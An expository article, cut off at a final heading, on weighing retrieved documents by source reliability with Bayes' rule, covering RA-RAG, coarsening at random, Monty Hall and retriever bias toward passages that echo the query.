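# Selection effects and strategic sources in Bayesian weighing of retrieved evidence

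## How does a reader weigh retrieved documents by the reliability of their sources?

Bayesian weighing of retrieved evidence uses probability theory to decide how far to believe documents that a search system has found. The problem is older than computers. Courts face it when they hear several fallible witnesses, and doctors face it when they have several imperfect tests. It became a practical problem for software when language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it, began to answer questions from retrieved documents. Some of those documents are wrong, and the simplest remedy is to give more weight to sources with better records, which works if the documents resemble a random sample of what people have written. But search systems pick passages that match the question, and some authors write specifically to be found and believed. Statisticians treat the distortion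 from selecting passages this way as a selection effect, and economists treat such authors as strategic sources.

### From a query to an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using both passages retrieved for that question and what it learned in training. Training alone doesn't give the model knowledge of a client's files or yesterday's news, and further training is expensive and often impossible for outsiders. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes RAG as the default way to supply models with knowledge they lack.

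Before any query arrives, software splits the stored documents into passages, and an encoder turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar matters get similar vectors. When a query arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector too. The retriever scores stored passages by taking the inner product of each passage's vector and the query's, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. A higher score means a closer match, and the retriever returns the few passages that score highest. Many systems add a keyword score, which handles names and code better, and then a reranker, which puts the leading candidates in a better order. The top few passages go into the prompt with the query, and the model writes its answer. In newer "agentic" systems, the model decides whether to search, for what, and when to stop, but it still searches an index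 of this kind.

Similarity scores don't measure truth. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) point out in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that a clinical guideline and a machine-written health post can have nearly the same vector if they cover the same topic. Standard systems leave the model to judge which is more reliable as it reads. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now outdated, did this. The models received science questions with supporting evidence from either an authoritative source or something like an anonymous post. They stated higher confidence with the better source, but their accuracy did not always improve. Calculating the documents' weights explicitly has the advantage that anyone can inspect the weights.

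### A document as a witness

Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, and it is simplest in terms of odds. (Odds of 1 to 99 on a claim are the same thing as a probability of 1%.) The likelihood ratio of an observation is how many times more probable that observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is then:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

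Prior odds describe the belief before an observation, and posterior odds describe it afterward. An observation that is equally probable whether the hypothesis is true or false has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it does not change the odds (University of Dundee, *Updating odds*).

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Updating* (2022) uses a medical example to show how prior odds and a likelihood ratio combine. About one person in 15,000 has Marfan syndrome, a genetic disorder. At least one of a certain set of eye features appears in 70% of people with the syndrome, compared with 7% of everyone else. Finding such a feature therefore has a likelihood ratio of 10 and moves the odds of the syndrome from about 1 to 15,000 to about 1 to 1,500. The patient still very probably does not have the syndrome, even though the evidence is fairly strong.

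A document can play the part of the eye feature. The observation is then that a certain source asserts a certain claim, and the reader needs to know how often the source would do so if the claim were true and how often if it were false. Haenni and Hartmann (2005), in *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources*, write *p* and *q* for these two probabilities and treat witnesses, experts and measuring instruments alike. If the claim has prior probability *h*, and *n* sources affirm it while *m* deny it, its posterior probability is

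*h* / [*h* + (1 − *h*) · (*q*/*p*)ⁿ · ((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))ᵐ]

This is the odds rule again, with one factor per source. Each affirmation multiplies the odds by *p*/*q* and each denial by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). Haenni and Hartmann trace a closely related formula to Laplace, and Boole worked out a version for a jury that returns a unanimous verdict.

Suppose a reader gives a claim odds of 1 to 99, and then finds that five sources, each right 80% of the time, all assert it. Here, "right 80% of the time" means that a source asserts the claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. Each assertion therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

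| Sources that agree | Combined ratio | Odds on the claim | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 4 | 4 to 99 | 4% |
| 2 | 16 | 16 to 99 | 14% |
| 3 | 64 | 64 to 99 | 39% |
| 4 | 256 | 256 to 99 | 72% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1,024 to 99 | 91% |

A single good source leaves an improbable claim improbable. Believing the claim at 80% because an 80% reliable source asserts it ignores the prior. Belief rises quickly as more independent sources agree, but a denial lowers the odds by the same factor that an assertion from an equally reliable source raises them. If four such sources asserted a claim with a 1% prior and a fifth denied it, the combined likelihood ratio would drop from 256 to 64 and belief would fall to 39%.

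*Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) does the same arithmetic in logarithms, so the reader adds instead of multiplying. The reader starts from the logarithm of the prior odds, −4.60 in the example, and adds 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4) for each source that agrees. Five agreeing sources bring the total to 2.34, which again corresponds to a probability of 91%. In this form the calculation is a weighted vote, which is easy to build into a search system. Reliability weighting, as the term is used here, gives each document a weight that depends only on how often its source is right.

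### Where the weights come from

RA-RAG, short for reliability-aware RAG, was a system of this type that Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, put forward. It divides the stored documents by source, which may be a news site or a single social media account. The language model answers the query once for each source, from that source's documents alone. Sources with nothing relevant yield "I don't know" and drop out, and the system groups together answers that mean the same thing in different words. It then picks the answer *u* with the largest value of

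Σᵢ *v*ᵢ · 1(*ŷ*ᵢ = *u*)

where *ŷ*ᵢ is the answer from source *i*, *v*ᵢ is that source's weight, and 1(·) counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

Finding the weights would normally take human fact-checkers, but Hwang and colleagues estimate them by checking the sources against one another. Their system generates test questions from the documents and starts every source with a weight of 1. It takes a weighted vote on each question and scores each source by *ŵ*ᵢ, the share of its answers that match the winning answer, leaving out "I don't know". It then resets the weights to *v*ᵢ = *Nŵ*ᵢ − 1, where *N* is the number of sources, and repeats the process until the weights converge.

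The odd-looking formula comes from research on paying crowds of people to label data. Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, showed that with *L* equally probable answers, and workers who pick each wrong answer equally often, the best possible weight for a worker of accuracy *w* is

ln[(*L* − 1)*w* / (1 − *w*)]

For two answers and an accuracy of 0.8, that weight is ln 4, the same amount each source adds in the five-source example. So the ideal weighted vote is Bayes' rule. Li and Yu's working method instead uses *Lw* − 1, a linear approximation that is good when accuracy is near the level of guessing. They preferred it because the logarithm grows without bound as an estimated accuracy approaches 1, and estimates are noisy. But the approximation gives excellent sources too little weight. With two answers, a source that is right 99%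 of the time should get 3.3 times the weight of an 80% source, but the approximation gives it only 1.6 times. Hwang and colleagues replace *L* with *N* because *N* sources can give at most *N* different answers. The resulting vote can pick a sensible winner but attaches no probability to it.

One test question asked when season 8 of the TV series *Shameless* would return. Of six sources, three gave no answer, two answered November 2018 and one answered November 2017, which was correct. A simple majority vote would choose 2018. But the two sources for 2018 had estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, against 0.89 for the source for 2017, so the formula gives 2018 a total weight of about 1.5 and 2017 a weight of 4.3. The exact rule would favour 2017 even more strongly. If those two dates were the only possibilities, an answer from a source that is right 26% of the time would be evidence against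 that answer, and the three answers together would favour 2017 by about 49 to 1.

Cross-checking is circular because a source counts as reliable if it agrees with other sources that count as reliable. Li and Yu proved an upper limit on the expected share of wrong answers after a single round of reweighting, but only when there are two possible answers, every worker labels every item and average accuracy is high enough, which for nine workers means roughly 80%. Hwang and colleagues built their artificial sources to average 60%, so that theorem doesn't cover them and the support for their method is experimental. In a test with nine sources, each right either 90% or 10% of the time, majority voting broke down once more than four were the 10% kind, while RA-RAG held up much better. They also tried the estimator on two politicians and a news account on the platform X. It put their reliability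 at 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, where fact-checks gave 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74. They expected it to do worse on specialised topics, where there is little to check against, and to miss a good source that suddenly turns bad, for instance when someone hacks an account.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon took a shorter route and chose the weights by hand. Their reranker scores a document *d* for a query *q* as

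score(*q*, *d*) = sim(*q*, *d*) × λ(*s*)

where sim is the usual similarity and λ(*s*) is a fixed number for the type of source. Peer-reviewed work gets 0.95, government pages 0.90, established news 0.75, reports by organisations 0.70, blogs 0.50, user posts 0.40, unknown sources 0.35 and AI-generated pages 0.30. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon call these assumptions about the health domain and make no claim to have learned them from data. The system fetches three times as many candidates as it needs and keeps those with the best adjusted scores.

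Unlike RA-RAG's weights, these numbers determine which passages the model sees, not how far to believe each one, and they are not likelihood ratios. If the top similarity is 1, a perfect match from an AI-generated page scores 0.30 and ranks below a peer-reviewed paper with a similarity of only 0.32. In a trial on 120 health documents and ten queries, the share of on-topic documents among the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72. Because λ contains no information about topic, this gain can only have come from the better source types being on topic more often in this small collection. The share of planted documents, ones put into the collection to change a system's answers, fell only from 0.32 to 0.28 and rose on two queries, even though all ten planted documents carried low-weight labels, which favoured the method. The result doesn't show what authors will do once they know which labels earn a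 high weight.

Other current systems mix the two approaches. Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, score a claim *c* by

log(1 + *n*) + α · trust + β · *r*

where *n* is the number of supporting claims from other sources, trust is a fixed score for the web domain, and *r* is the passage's retrieval score. Agreement is meant to dominate, but each further supporter adds less than the one before. In the five-source example every one of them adds the same 1.39.

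### What the figure of 91% takes for granted

The product 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 is correct only under three assumptions, none of which appears in the formula.

RA-RAG measures a source's reliability on a set of test questions, and the reranker assigns reliability to a whole class of publisher. Both then apply the figure to whatever passages the retriever returns, which assumes that a source's error rate is the same among the documents shown to the reader as among the rest. Suppose a source asserts a claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, and that the assertion, once made, reaches the reader with probability *s*₁ if the claim is true and *s*₀ if it is false. The likelihood ratio of seeing the assertion is then (0.8 × *s*₁)/(0.2 × *s*₀), which equals 4 exactly when *s*₁ = *s*₀. The process that determines *s*₁ and *s*₀, whether a machine or a person runs it, is called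 the selection rule. Naive updating means updating on what a document says while ignoring the selection rule. The general condition under which naive updating gives the right answer is called coarsening at random.

*Sources err independently, given the truth.* Once the reader knows whether the claim is true, learning that one source is mistaken must not change the chance that the others are. Haenni and Hartmann adopt this assumption as an explicit simplification. Under it, the chance that all five sources assert the claim is 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125, if the claim is false, and 0.8⁵, about 1 in 3, if it is true; the ratio of these two figures is the 1,024. For sources with a common origin, Wu suggests multiplying the summed log-ratios by 1/(1 + ρ(*n* − 1)), where ρ measures how strongly their errors are correlated. At ρ = 0 the five sources keep their combined ratio of 1,024. As ρ approaches 1,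 the ratio falls to that of a single source, and belief in the example goes back to 4%. Wu offers this as a rule of thumb and has not fitted it to data.

Some methods assume that documents the reader does not see carry no information. Li and Yu let a missing label contribute nothing to the score, and RA-RAG treats "I don't know" the same way. Counting silence as a partial denial instead can greatly change the result. In an example of Wu's, a claim has a prior probability of 20%, and each source affirms it with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. Suppose two sources affirm the claim. If one other source had the chance to affirm it and did not, the claim's probability ends at 39%; if four others had that chance and did not, it ends at about 0.1%. Wu does not automatically apply this reasoning to retrieval, where a passage that the search failed to return is "absent rather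 than silent".

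## When can a reader ignore how a document came to be shown?

Naive updating can go badly wrong even when every statement the reader sees is true. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, shows this with a coin that favours either heads or tails by 2 to 1, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to mention.

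### Three heads out of ten

Suppose the speaker chose flips 4, 6 and 9 in advance and would have reported them whatever they showed. The probability of heads on those three flips is (2/3)³ = 8/27 for a heads-biased coin and (1/3)³ = 1/27 for a tails-biased coin. The likelihood ratio is 8, so a reader who started at even odds should be 89% confident that the coin favours heads. Naive updating gives the same answer because it uses only the three heads.

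Now suppose the speaker names every head. Silence about the other seven flips then means that they were tails, and the ratio becomes

(2/3)³(1/3)⁷ / [(1/3)³(2/3)⁷] = 2³/2⁷ = 1/16

The same words now favour a tails-biased coin by 16 to 1, and belief in a heads bias drops to 6%. The selection rule enters the calculation as *s*₁ and *s*₀ did for documents. Given that flips 4, 6 and 9 are heads, this speaker names exactly those three with probability (1/3)⁷ if the coin favours heads and (2/3)⁷ if it favours tails. So *s*₁/*s*₀ is 1/128, and 8 × 1/128 = 1/16.

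A speaker might also report three heads whenever there are at least three, picking them at random from all the heads. Under this rule the numbers 4, 6 and 9 carry no information, because each of the 120 possible sets of three flips is as likely as any other to be the one named, whichever way the coin leans. The reader learns only that there were at least three heads. If we divide the total probability into 3¹⁰ = 59,049 equal parts, the heads-biased coin produces zero, one or two heads in 1 + 20 + 180 = 201 of them, and the tails-biased coin in 1,024 + 5,120 + 11,520 = 17,664. The ratio is therefore

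(59,049 − 201) / (59,049 − 17,664) = 58,848 / 41,385 ≈ 1.42

which brings belief in a heads bias to 59%. Small changes to the rule matter too. If the speaker names the *first* three heads and stops, then flips 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 must all have been tails, and the ratio is 2³/2⁶ = 1/8.

### The same door, four hosts

The Monty Hall puzzle has the same structure. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and there are goats behind the other two. The contestant picks door 1. The host opens door 3, revealing a goat, and offers a switch to door 2. Whether doors 1 and 2 are still equally likely depends on how the host behaves. The odds of door 1 against door 2 equal the chance that the contestant would see a goat behind door 3 if the car were behind door 1, divided by the chance of seeing it if the car were behind door 2. Most people update naively, reasoning that the two doors were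 equally likely before and still are.

| What the host does | Chance of this sight if the car is behind door 1 | Chance if it is behind door 2 | Probability of door 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always opens another door with a goat, tossing a fair coin if there are two | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Always opens door 3, whatever is behind it | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Opens a door with a goat only if the contestant has picked the car | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
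| Opens a door with a goat, by a fair coin toss, before hearing the contestant's pick | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The top row is the standard puzzle, where switching wins two times in three. Yudkowsky contrasts it with the hosts in the next two rows. *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference* (Jaeger, 2011) adds a host who opens a door early. Like the standard host, he knows where the car is and deliberately avoids it, yet naive updating gives the right answer. So the host's knowledge can't be the cause of the error. The standard host has to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2 but can choose between two doors if it is behind door 1, so he is twice as likely to open door 3 in the first case. The early host has two doors to choose from in both cases.

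### Two lists of possibilities

Grünwald and Halpern (2003), in *Updating Probabilities*, trace the error to the list of possibilities to which people apply Bayes' rule. What they call the naive space lists only what might be true. The sophisticated space lists each combination of what is true and what the observer sees. For the standard puzzle the naive space has three entries, one for each door, each with probability 1/3. The sophisticated space has four:

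- car behind door 1, host opens door 2: 1/6
- car behind door 1, host opens door 3: 1/6
- car behind door 2, host opens door 3: 1/3
- car behind door 3, host opens door 2: 1/3

When door 3 opens, the contestant crosses out the entries that conflict with it. In the naive space, two equal entries remain, so door 1 has probability 1/2. In the sophisticated space, the remaining entries have probabilities 1/6 and 1/3, so door 1 has probability 1/3 after rescaling. The arithmetic is correct both times, but the naive space leaves out the host's behaviour. For retrieved documents, the naive space covers whether a claim is true and what sources wrote about it, and the sophisticated space adds which of their documents the search returned.

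Always using the larger space would be safest, but readers often can't build it. They may not know the probabilities, such as how often the host opens door 3 when he could open either, or even what else they could have seen. Grünwald and Halpern discuss a puzzle about a lost soldier, Judy Benjamin, whose headquarters radios that *if* she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in a certain part of it. To work out what the message implies, she would need to list everything headquarters might have said instead, and she could hardly have drawn up that list before the message came. Size is also a problem, since a record of which of 100 people have a disease has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states before anyone reports anything about them. Abram Demski has also asked whether a reasoner can compute the right beliefs about filtered evidence at all. It is therefore useful to know when the small space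 is enough.

### The condition

Let *w* be a possible state of the world, and let a report *U* be the set of states that it leaves open. Opening door 3 amounts to the report {1, 2}. If all reports are true, coarsening at random requires that

Pr(shown *U* | *w*) = Pr(shown *U* | *w*′) for every *w* and *w*′ in *U*

leaving aside states that have no probability of occurring. In words, the chance of being shown a given report is the same in every state that the report leaves open. Heitjan and Rubin formulated the condition in 1991. The report is "coarse" because it gives a set of states where the truth is a single one.

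Bayes' rule in the sophisticated space shows why this is what naive updating needs:

Pr(*w* | shown *U*) = Pr(shown *U* | *w*) · Pr(*w*) / Σᵥ Pr(shown *U* | *v*) · Pr(*v*)

where the sum runs over all states *v* in *U*. If every Pr(shown *U* | *v*) is the same number, that number cancels and leaves Pr(*w*)/Pr(*U*), which is the naive answer. If the chances differ, naive updating gives too little probability to the states in which the report was more likely to appear and too much to the rest.

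For the coin, a state includes the exact sequence of ten results, and the report about flips 4, 6 and 9 is consistent with 2⁷ = 128 sequences. A speaker who chose those flips in advance makes the report in all 128 cases, so the condition holds. A speaker who names every head makes it only when the other seven flips are tails. A speaker who picks three heads at random makes it with probability 1 if there are no other heads, 1/4 if there is one more, and 1/120 if all ten flips are heads. This last speaker's report is most probable when the other flips are all tails, which lowers the ratio from 8 to 1.42.

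Unlike these reports, documents can be wrong. They fit the same framework if the state includes both what each source wrote and whether the claim is true. "This source asserts the claim" is then a true report even when the claim is false, and coarsening at random implies that *s*₁ = *s*₀.

### Why Monty Hall fails the test

If the condition held in the standard puzzle, the host would make the report {1, 2} with the same probability, say *g*₁₂, wherever it was true, and likewise the report {1, 3} with some probability *g*₁₃. The host always makes exactly one report, so in each state the probabilities of the reports that are true there must add up to 1:

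- car behind door 2: *g*₁₂ = 1
- car behind door 3: *g*₁₃ = 1
- car behind door 1: *g*₁₂ + *g*₁₃ = 1

No pair of numbers satisfies all three equations. So naive updating fails for at least one of the doors the host might open, whatever he does when the car is behind door 1. Suppose he opens door 3 whenever he can. The naive 50% is then correct if the contestant sees door 3 open, but if the host opens door 2, the car is certainly behind door 3.

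Grünwald and Halpern work through the argument for an older puzzle of the same form. Two of three prisoners will be executed, and one of the three asks the jailer to name another prisoner who will die. Naive updating lowers the prisoner's estimate of his own chance of execution from 2/3 to 1/2 whichever name he hears. That can't be right, because if every possible answer would lower his estimate, he could have lowered it without asking.

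Naive updating can give the wrong probability even when the source has no motive to mislead. *Robust Probability Updating* (van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2015) describes someone who rolls a fair die and reports either that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}, tossing a coin when both are true. After the first report, naive updating gives a 3 a probability of 1/4. But in 6,000 rolls, a 3 comes up about 1,000 times and leads to that report about 500 times, while the report occurs about 3,000 times in all. The right probability is therefore 500/3,000, or 1/6. A 1 has a probability of 1/3 because it always leads to the report. The paper also develops a cautious way of updating for readers who don't know how the reporter chooses when both reports are true.

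### How often the condition holds

Naive updating fails here because the two reports overlap. If the person with the die could report only {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}, each roll would allow just one report, and naive updating would be right. Questionnaires that ask for a decade of birth work this way. Grünwald and Halpern prove that the condition holds whatever the probabilities only when no two possible reports overlap. *Safe Probability* (2016) applies this to Monty Hall, where a contestant who doesn't know the host's habits can still tell from the overlap that naive updating is unsafe.

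Overlapping reports can still satisfy the condition if the choice of where to look does not depend on the truth. Grünwald and Halpern imagine an observer who picks one of several sensors at random and reports its reading. Each sensor sorts the states into groups that don't overlap. A speaker who draws three numbers from a hat and reports how those flips came out does the same thing, so three heads again have a ratio of 8.

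There are other ways to satisfy the condition, but most fail if the probabilities change slightly. For the host who opens a door early, the three possible reports are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. The condition holds only if each report has probability 1/2 whenever it is true, so the host's coin has to be exactly fair. If the host instead opens the lower-numbered of his two doors 70% of the time, a contestant who has picked door 1 and sees a goat behind door 2 should give door 1 a probability of 70%. Jaeger argues that only the lottery of sensors still satisfies the condition after small changes of this kind. Gill and Grünwald (2008), in *An Algorithmic and a Geometric Characterization of Coarsening at Random*, dispute that notion of fragility, since fair coins and dice are ordinary objects, but they agree that the other cases will be very rare in practice.

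Equations of the same kind explain why Grünwald and Halpern expect the condition to hold so seldom. There is one unknown for each possible report and one equation for each kind of state, where a kind of state is a combination of reports that could be true together. With *n* reports there can be as many as 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, so the equations can far outnumber the unknowns and often have no solution. With three reports, the condition can hold only in a few special arrangements, for instance if exactly one report is true in every state, or exactly two. This result is about which arrangements allow the condition to hold exactly. They did not survey real sources, and a small violation may do little harm. For example, if *s*₁ is 10% larger than *s*₀, the odds on the claim should be only 10% higher than the naive ones.

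More worrying, a reader can't detect a violation of coarsening at random from the reports alone. Grünwald and Halpern cite a 1997 proof by Gill, van der Laan and Robins that any set of report frequencies is compatible with the condition. Someone who studies only the documents a search returned therefore can't tell whether the selection was harmless. They also need to know either how the selection worked or which states are possible. For example, knowing that the car could be behind any of the three doors is enough to show that the condition fails for the standard Monty Hall host.

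### Rubin and missing data

Statisticians came to this problem through missing data. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) gives two conditions under which a Bayesian analyst may ignore the process that caused the data to be missing. The data must be "missing at random", and the parameter that governs the missingness must be "distinct" from the one the analyst wants to estimate.

Data are missing at random when, given the values the analyst can see, the probability of this pattern of gaps is the same whatever the missing values are. Jaeger gives the example of a clinic that performs a second test only on patients whose first test was positive. Whether the second result is missing depends on the patient's health, but only through the first result, which is on record. A patient with a negative first test would have no second result, whatever that result would have been, so the gap adds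 nothing to what the analyst already knows. If the clinic performed both tests on everyone and then deleted negative second results, the gaps would be informative and the condition would fail. In Jaeger's framework, missing at random is the special case of coarsening at random in which each value is either fully visible or absent.

Rubin's other condition, that the analyst's prior treats the parameters for the data and for the missingness as independent, is easier to overlook. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) prove in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that if this condition holds and the data are missing at random, a Bayesian gets the same answer with or without a model of the missingness. Suppose every patient in a drug trial is equally likely to drop out, but harmful drugs tend to have higher dropout rates. Then the number who left is evidence about the drug, even though which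 patients left is not.

The more familiar danger in a trial is that patients leave because of how the drug affects them. Grünwald and Halpern describe a study that measures blood pressure before and after treatment and has no final reading for the dropouts. In an actual study that they cite, physicians judged the effect on dropouts to be very different from the effect on other patients, which conflicts with the simplest assumption, that both groups would have shown the same spread of changes.

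Seaman and colleagues also found that statisticians had been using "missing at random" for two different requirements. Some, like Rubin, apply it only to the gaps that actually occurred, and others apply it to every pattern of gaps that could have occurred. Heitjan and another statistician, Diggle, once considered a data set with no gaps, in which values could have gone missing for reasons connected with their size. Heitjan said the data were missing at random and Diggle said they were not, because they used different definitions. Rubin's weaker requirement is enough for a Bayesian with one data set, which is why the contestant who sees door 3 open can safely update naively if the host opens that door whenever he can. A system that updates naively on every query needs the stronger requirement.

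Recent papers both use and question the assumption of coarsening at random. *Robust estimation of occupation probabilities for coarsened multistate processes* (2026) relies on it to compare treatments when some subjects' records end early. *Non-ignorable fuzziness in granular counts* (2026), which studies imprecise counts in RNA data, finds that the assumption typically fails when the chance of a particular vague report varies with the true count.

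### Does filtering excuse a reader from believing anything?

If a report's weight depends on a selection rule that readers seldom know, they could dismiss any unwelcome document by pointing out that somebody selected it. Yudkowsky warned against using his argument about filtering this way, as a "Fully General Counterargument" that works equally well against every piece of evidence.

Dismissing a report means giving it a likelihood ratio of 1, and none of the speakers in the coin example justifies that. Their ratios were 8, 1.42, 1/8 and 1/16, and under two of the rules the report is substantial evidence for a tails bias. Some rules can bring the ratio close to 1. If the speaker who picks three heads at random had thirty flips to choose from, at least three heads would be almost certain with either coin, and the ratio would be about 1.0007. But a reader needs a reason to think the speaker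 had that much material and chose from it that way, and the same reasoning would then apply to reports the reader likes. *Filtered Evidence*, an index page on LessWrong, the forum that carries Yudkowsky's essay, describes such evidence as potentially very misleading but still useful with care.

Yudkowsky's own reply depends on what the reader already knows. People who are annoyed by an argument against their side usually know the dispute and have probably heard their own side's best points. The speaker's selection then gives them no reason to suppose there is more evidence for their side that they haven't seen, so the awkward fact keeps its weight. This holds exactly in the coin example. If the reader has already seen the other seven flips, learning that flips 4, 6 and 9 were heads has a likelihood ratio of 8 whichever of the rules the speaker follows, because once the full sequence is fixed,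 the speaker's choice no longer depends on which way the coin leans.

This reply is only as good as the reader's knowledge of the other seven flips, and people with strong opinions may overestimate how much of the case they have heard. Yudkowsky advises anyone hearing about a question for the first time, and from only one side, to be very cautious. People who look something up because they don't know the answer are often in that position. Courts try to compensate for one-sided evidence by hearing two opposed parties, on the theory that at least one will have a motive to present any given piece of evidence. A search that returns the five passages closest to a question has no comparable way of showing what they omit.

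## What does picking passages by their match to the query do to their weight?

A retriever ranks passages by how closely their text matches the query. Because that text depends partly on what a passage asserts, the ranking can favor some answers over others, even though the retriever isn't designed to.

Many retrievers divide the inner product of the query's and the passage's vectors by the lengths of both, which gives the cosine of the angle between them. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, write this score as

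sim(*Q*, *D*) = *M*(*Q*) · *M*(*D*) / (‖*M*(*Q*)‖ ‖*M*(*D*)‖)

Here *M*(*Q*) and *M*(*D*) are the vectors for the query and the document, and only their directions matter. The vectors are compressed summaries that reflect a text's vocabulary, topic, style and, to some degree, the position it takes.

For the query "coffee damages the heart", a passage containing that sentence will tend to rank above one reporting no link between caffeine and cardiac disease, other things being equal, because the first matches the query in topic, vocabulary and assertion, and the second only in topic. Even spelling can matter. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) found that for the query "When was Seyhun born?", retrievers favoured a passage with that spelling over an otherwise identical one about "Houshang Seyhoun", though both gave the date of birth.

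### Five supporting passages out of five

Suppose every document on a question either supports a claim or opposes it, and that 70% support it if it is true and 30% if it is false. A reader sees five passages, all of which support the claim. If they are a random sample from a large collection, each has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, and together they favour the claim by (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1.

Now suppose the retriever is *k* times as likely to pick any given supporting passage as any given opposing one. If supporting passages make up a share *a* of the collection, their share of what the retriever picks is

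*ka* / (*ka* + 1 − *a*)

With *k* = 9, this is 6.3/6.6, or 95%, if the claim is true and 2.7/3.4, or 79%, if it is false. Because a supporting passage is likely to turn up in either case, its likelihood ratio is only 1.20, and five of them favour the claim by about 2.5 to 1.

If *b* is the share of supporting documents when the claim is false, the ratio for one supporting passage is

(*a*/*b*) · (*kb* + 1 − *b*) / (*ka* + 1 − *a*)

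As *k* grows, the second fraction approaches *b*/*a*, so the whole ratio approaches 1. A retriever that returned only supporting passages would return five whether the claim was true or false, as long as five existed.

| How many times likelier a supporting passage is to be picked | Ratio for one passage | Ratio for five | Belief, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (random sample) | 2.33 | 69 | 99% |
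| 1.5 | 1.99 | 31 | 97% |
| 3 | 1.56 | 9.1 | 90% |
| 9 | 1.20 | 2.5 | 72% |
| 50 | 1.04 | 1.2 | 55% |

A retriever with no access to the truth can still violate coarsening at random, which requires *s*₁ = *s*₀, because passages compete for places in the top five. If the claim is false, fewer passages support it, so each supporting passage has a better chance of getting a place. For *k* = 9, *s*₁/*s*₀ is 3.4/6.6, or 0.52, and multiplying 2.33 by this ratio gives 1.20 again.

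The same preference makes an opposing passage more informative. Such a passage counts against the claim by 2.3 to 1 in a random sample, but by 4.5 to 1 when retrieval favours supporting passages ninefold (*k* = 9). Accounting for the preference can therefore reverse the verdict. With four supporting passages and one opposing passage, naive updating favours the claim by nearly 13 to 1, but updating with *k* = 9 disfavours it by 2.2 to 1.

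### Documents the reader would have seen anyway

None of this applies to a document the reader would have read whatever it said. A doctor who always checks the same national guideline, or an investor who looks up a company's annual report by name, has chosen the document before knowing its contents. Then *s*₁ = *s*₀, and a supporting document keeps its ratio of 2.33, just as the three heads kept their ratio of 8 when the speaker chose flips 4, 6 and 9 in advance. Five such documents, written independently, would favour the claim by 69 to 1.

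The same guideline can deserve different weights depending on how it reached the doctor reading it. It counts for less if a search returned it because its wording agreed with the query than if the doctor opened it out of habit. A search creates no selection effect when it leaves nothing out. If only five passages on the question exist and the search returns all five, the retriever's preferences affect only their order.

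### How strongly do retrievers favour one side?

The ninefold preference above is only an illustration, but several experiments have found some preference. *Beyond Relevance* (2024) tested retrievers with neutrally worded queries on a collection with equal numbers of documents on each side. The retrievers still returned supporting documents more often, so the imbalance must have come from them and not from the collection.

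In *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, Chen and Choi (2024) assembled about 3,200 contentious questions, such as whether ChatGPT will do more harm than good. For every retriever tested, when the top five passages covered only one side, it was significantly more often the supporting side. They then used statements of one side's view as queries and measured how far the results favored the supporting side as (*p* − *n*)/*p*, where *p* and *n* are the percentages of passages that support and oppose the proposition. Supporting statements raised this figure and opposing statements lowered it, an effect they call "retriever sycophancy".

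The missing views were usually available. In a large snapshot of the web, the best retriever's top five passages covered every listed view on about 40% of questions, while a pool of the top hundred passages from each of several weaker retrievers did so on 89%. A language model judged which passages expressed which view. It matched human labels 88% of the time, but always answering "no" would have matched them 83% of the time. Still, its mistakes could produce the sycophancy result only if they depended on the wording of the query.

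Results from Sparacino and colleagues suggest the preference is often much weaker than ninefold. They gave three embedding models instructions that specified a side, such as "Find statements rejecting" followed by a claim. The best model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, still returned arguments for the wrong side 39.7% of the time, so it found at most 1.5 arguments on the requested side for each one on the other. Deleting the word that specified the side barely changed the similarity scores. A reranker, which processes the query and passage together, only reduced the error to 38.5%. But when they trained the model on pairs of opposed arguments, 95% of its results were on the requested side and 2% on the other, a ratio of nearly 50 to 1.

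If the two sides were equally common in the collection, these ratios correspond roughly to the second and last rows of the table. Five supporting passages would then be worth at least 31 to 1 with the untrained model and about 1.2 to 1 with the trained one. An instruction to find one side differs from a query that asserts a claim, so these figures don't apply directly to ordinary searches. They do show that a retriever can supply almost no evidence about who is right because it follows the user's wishes well.

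### People who search in the words of what they believe

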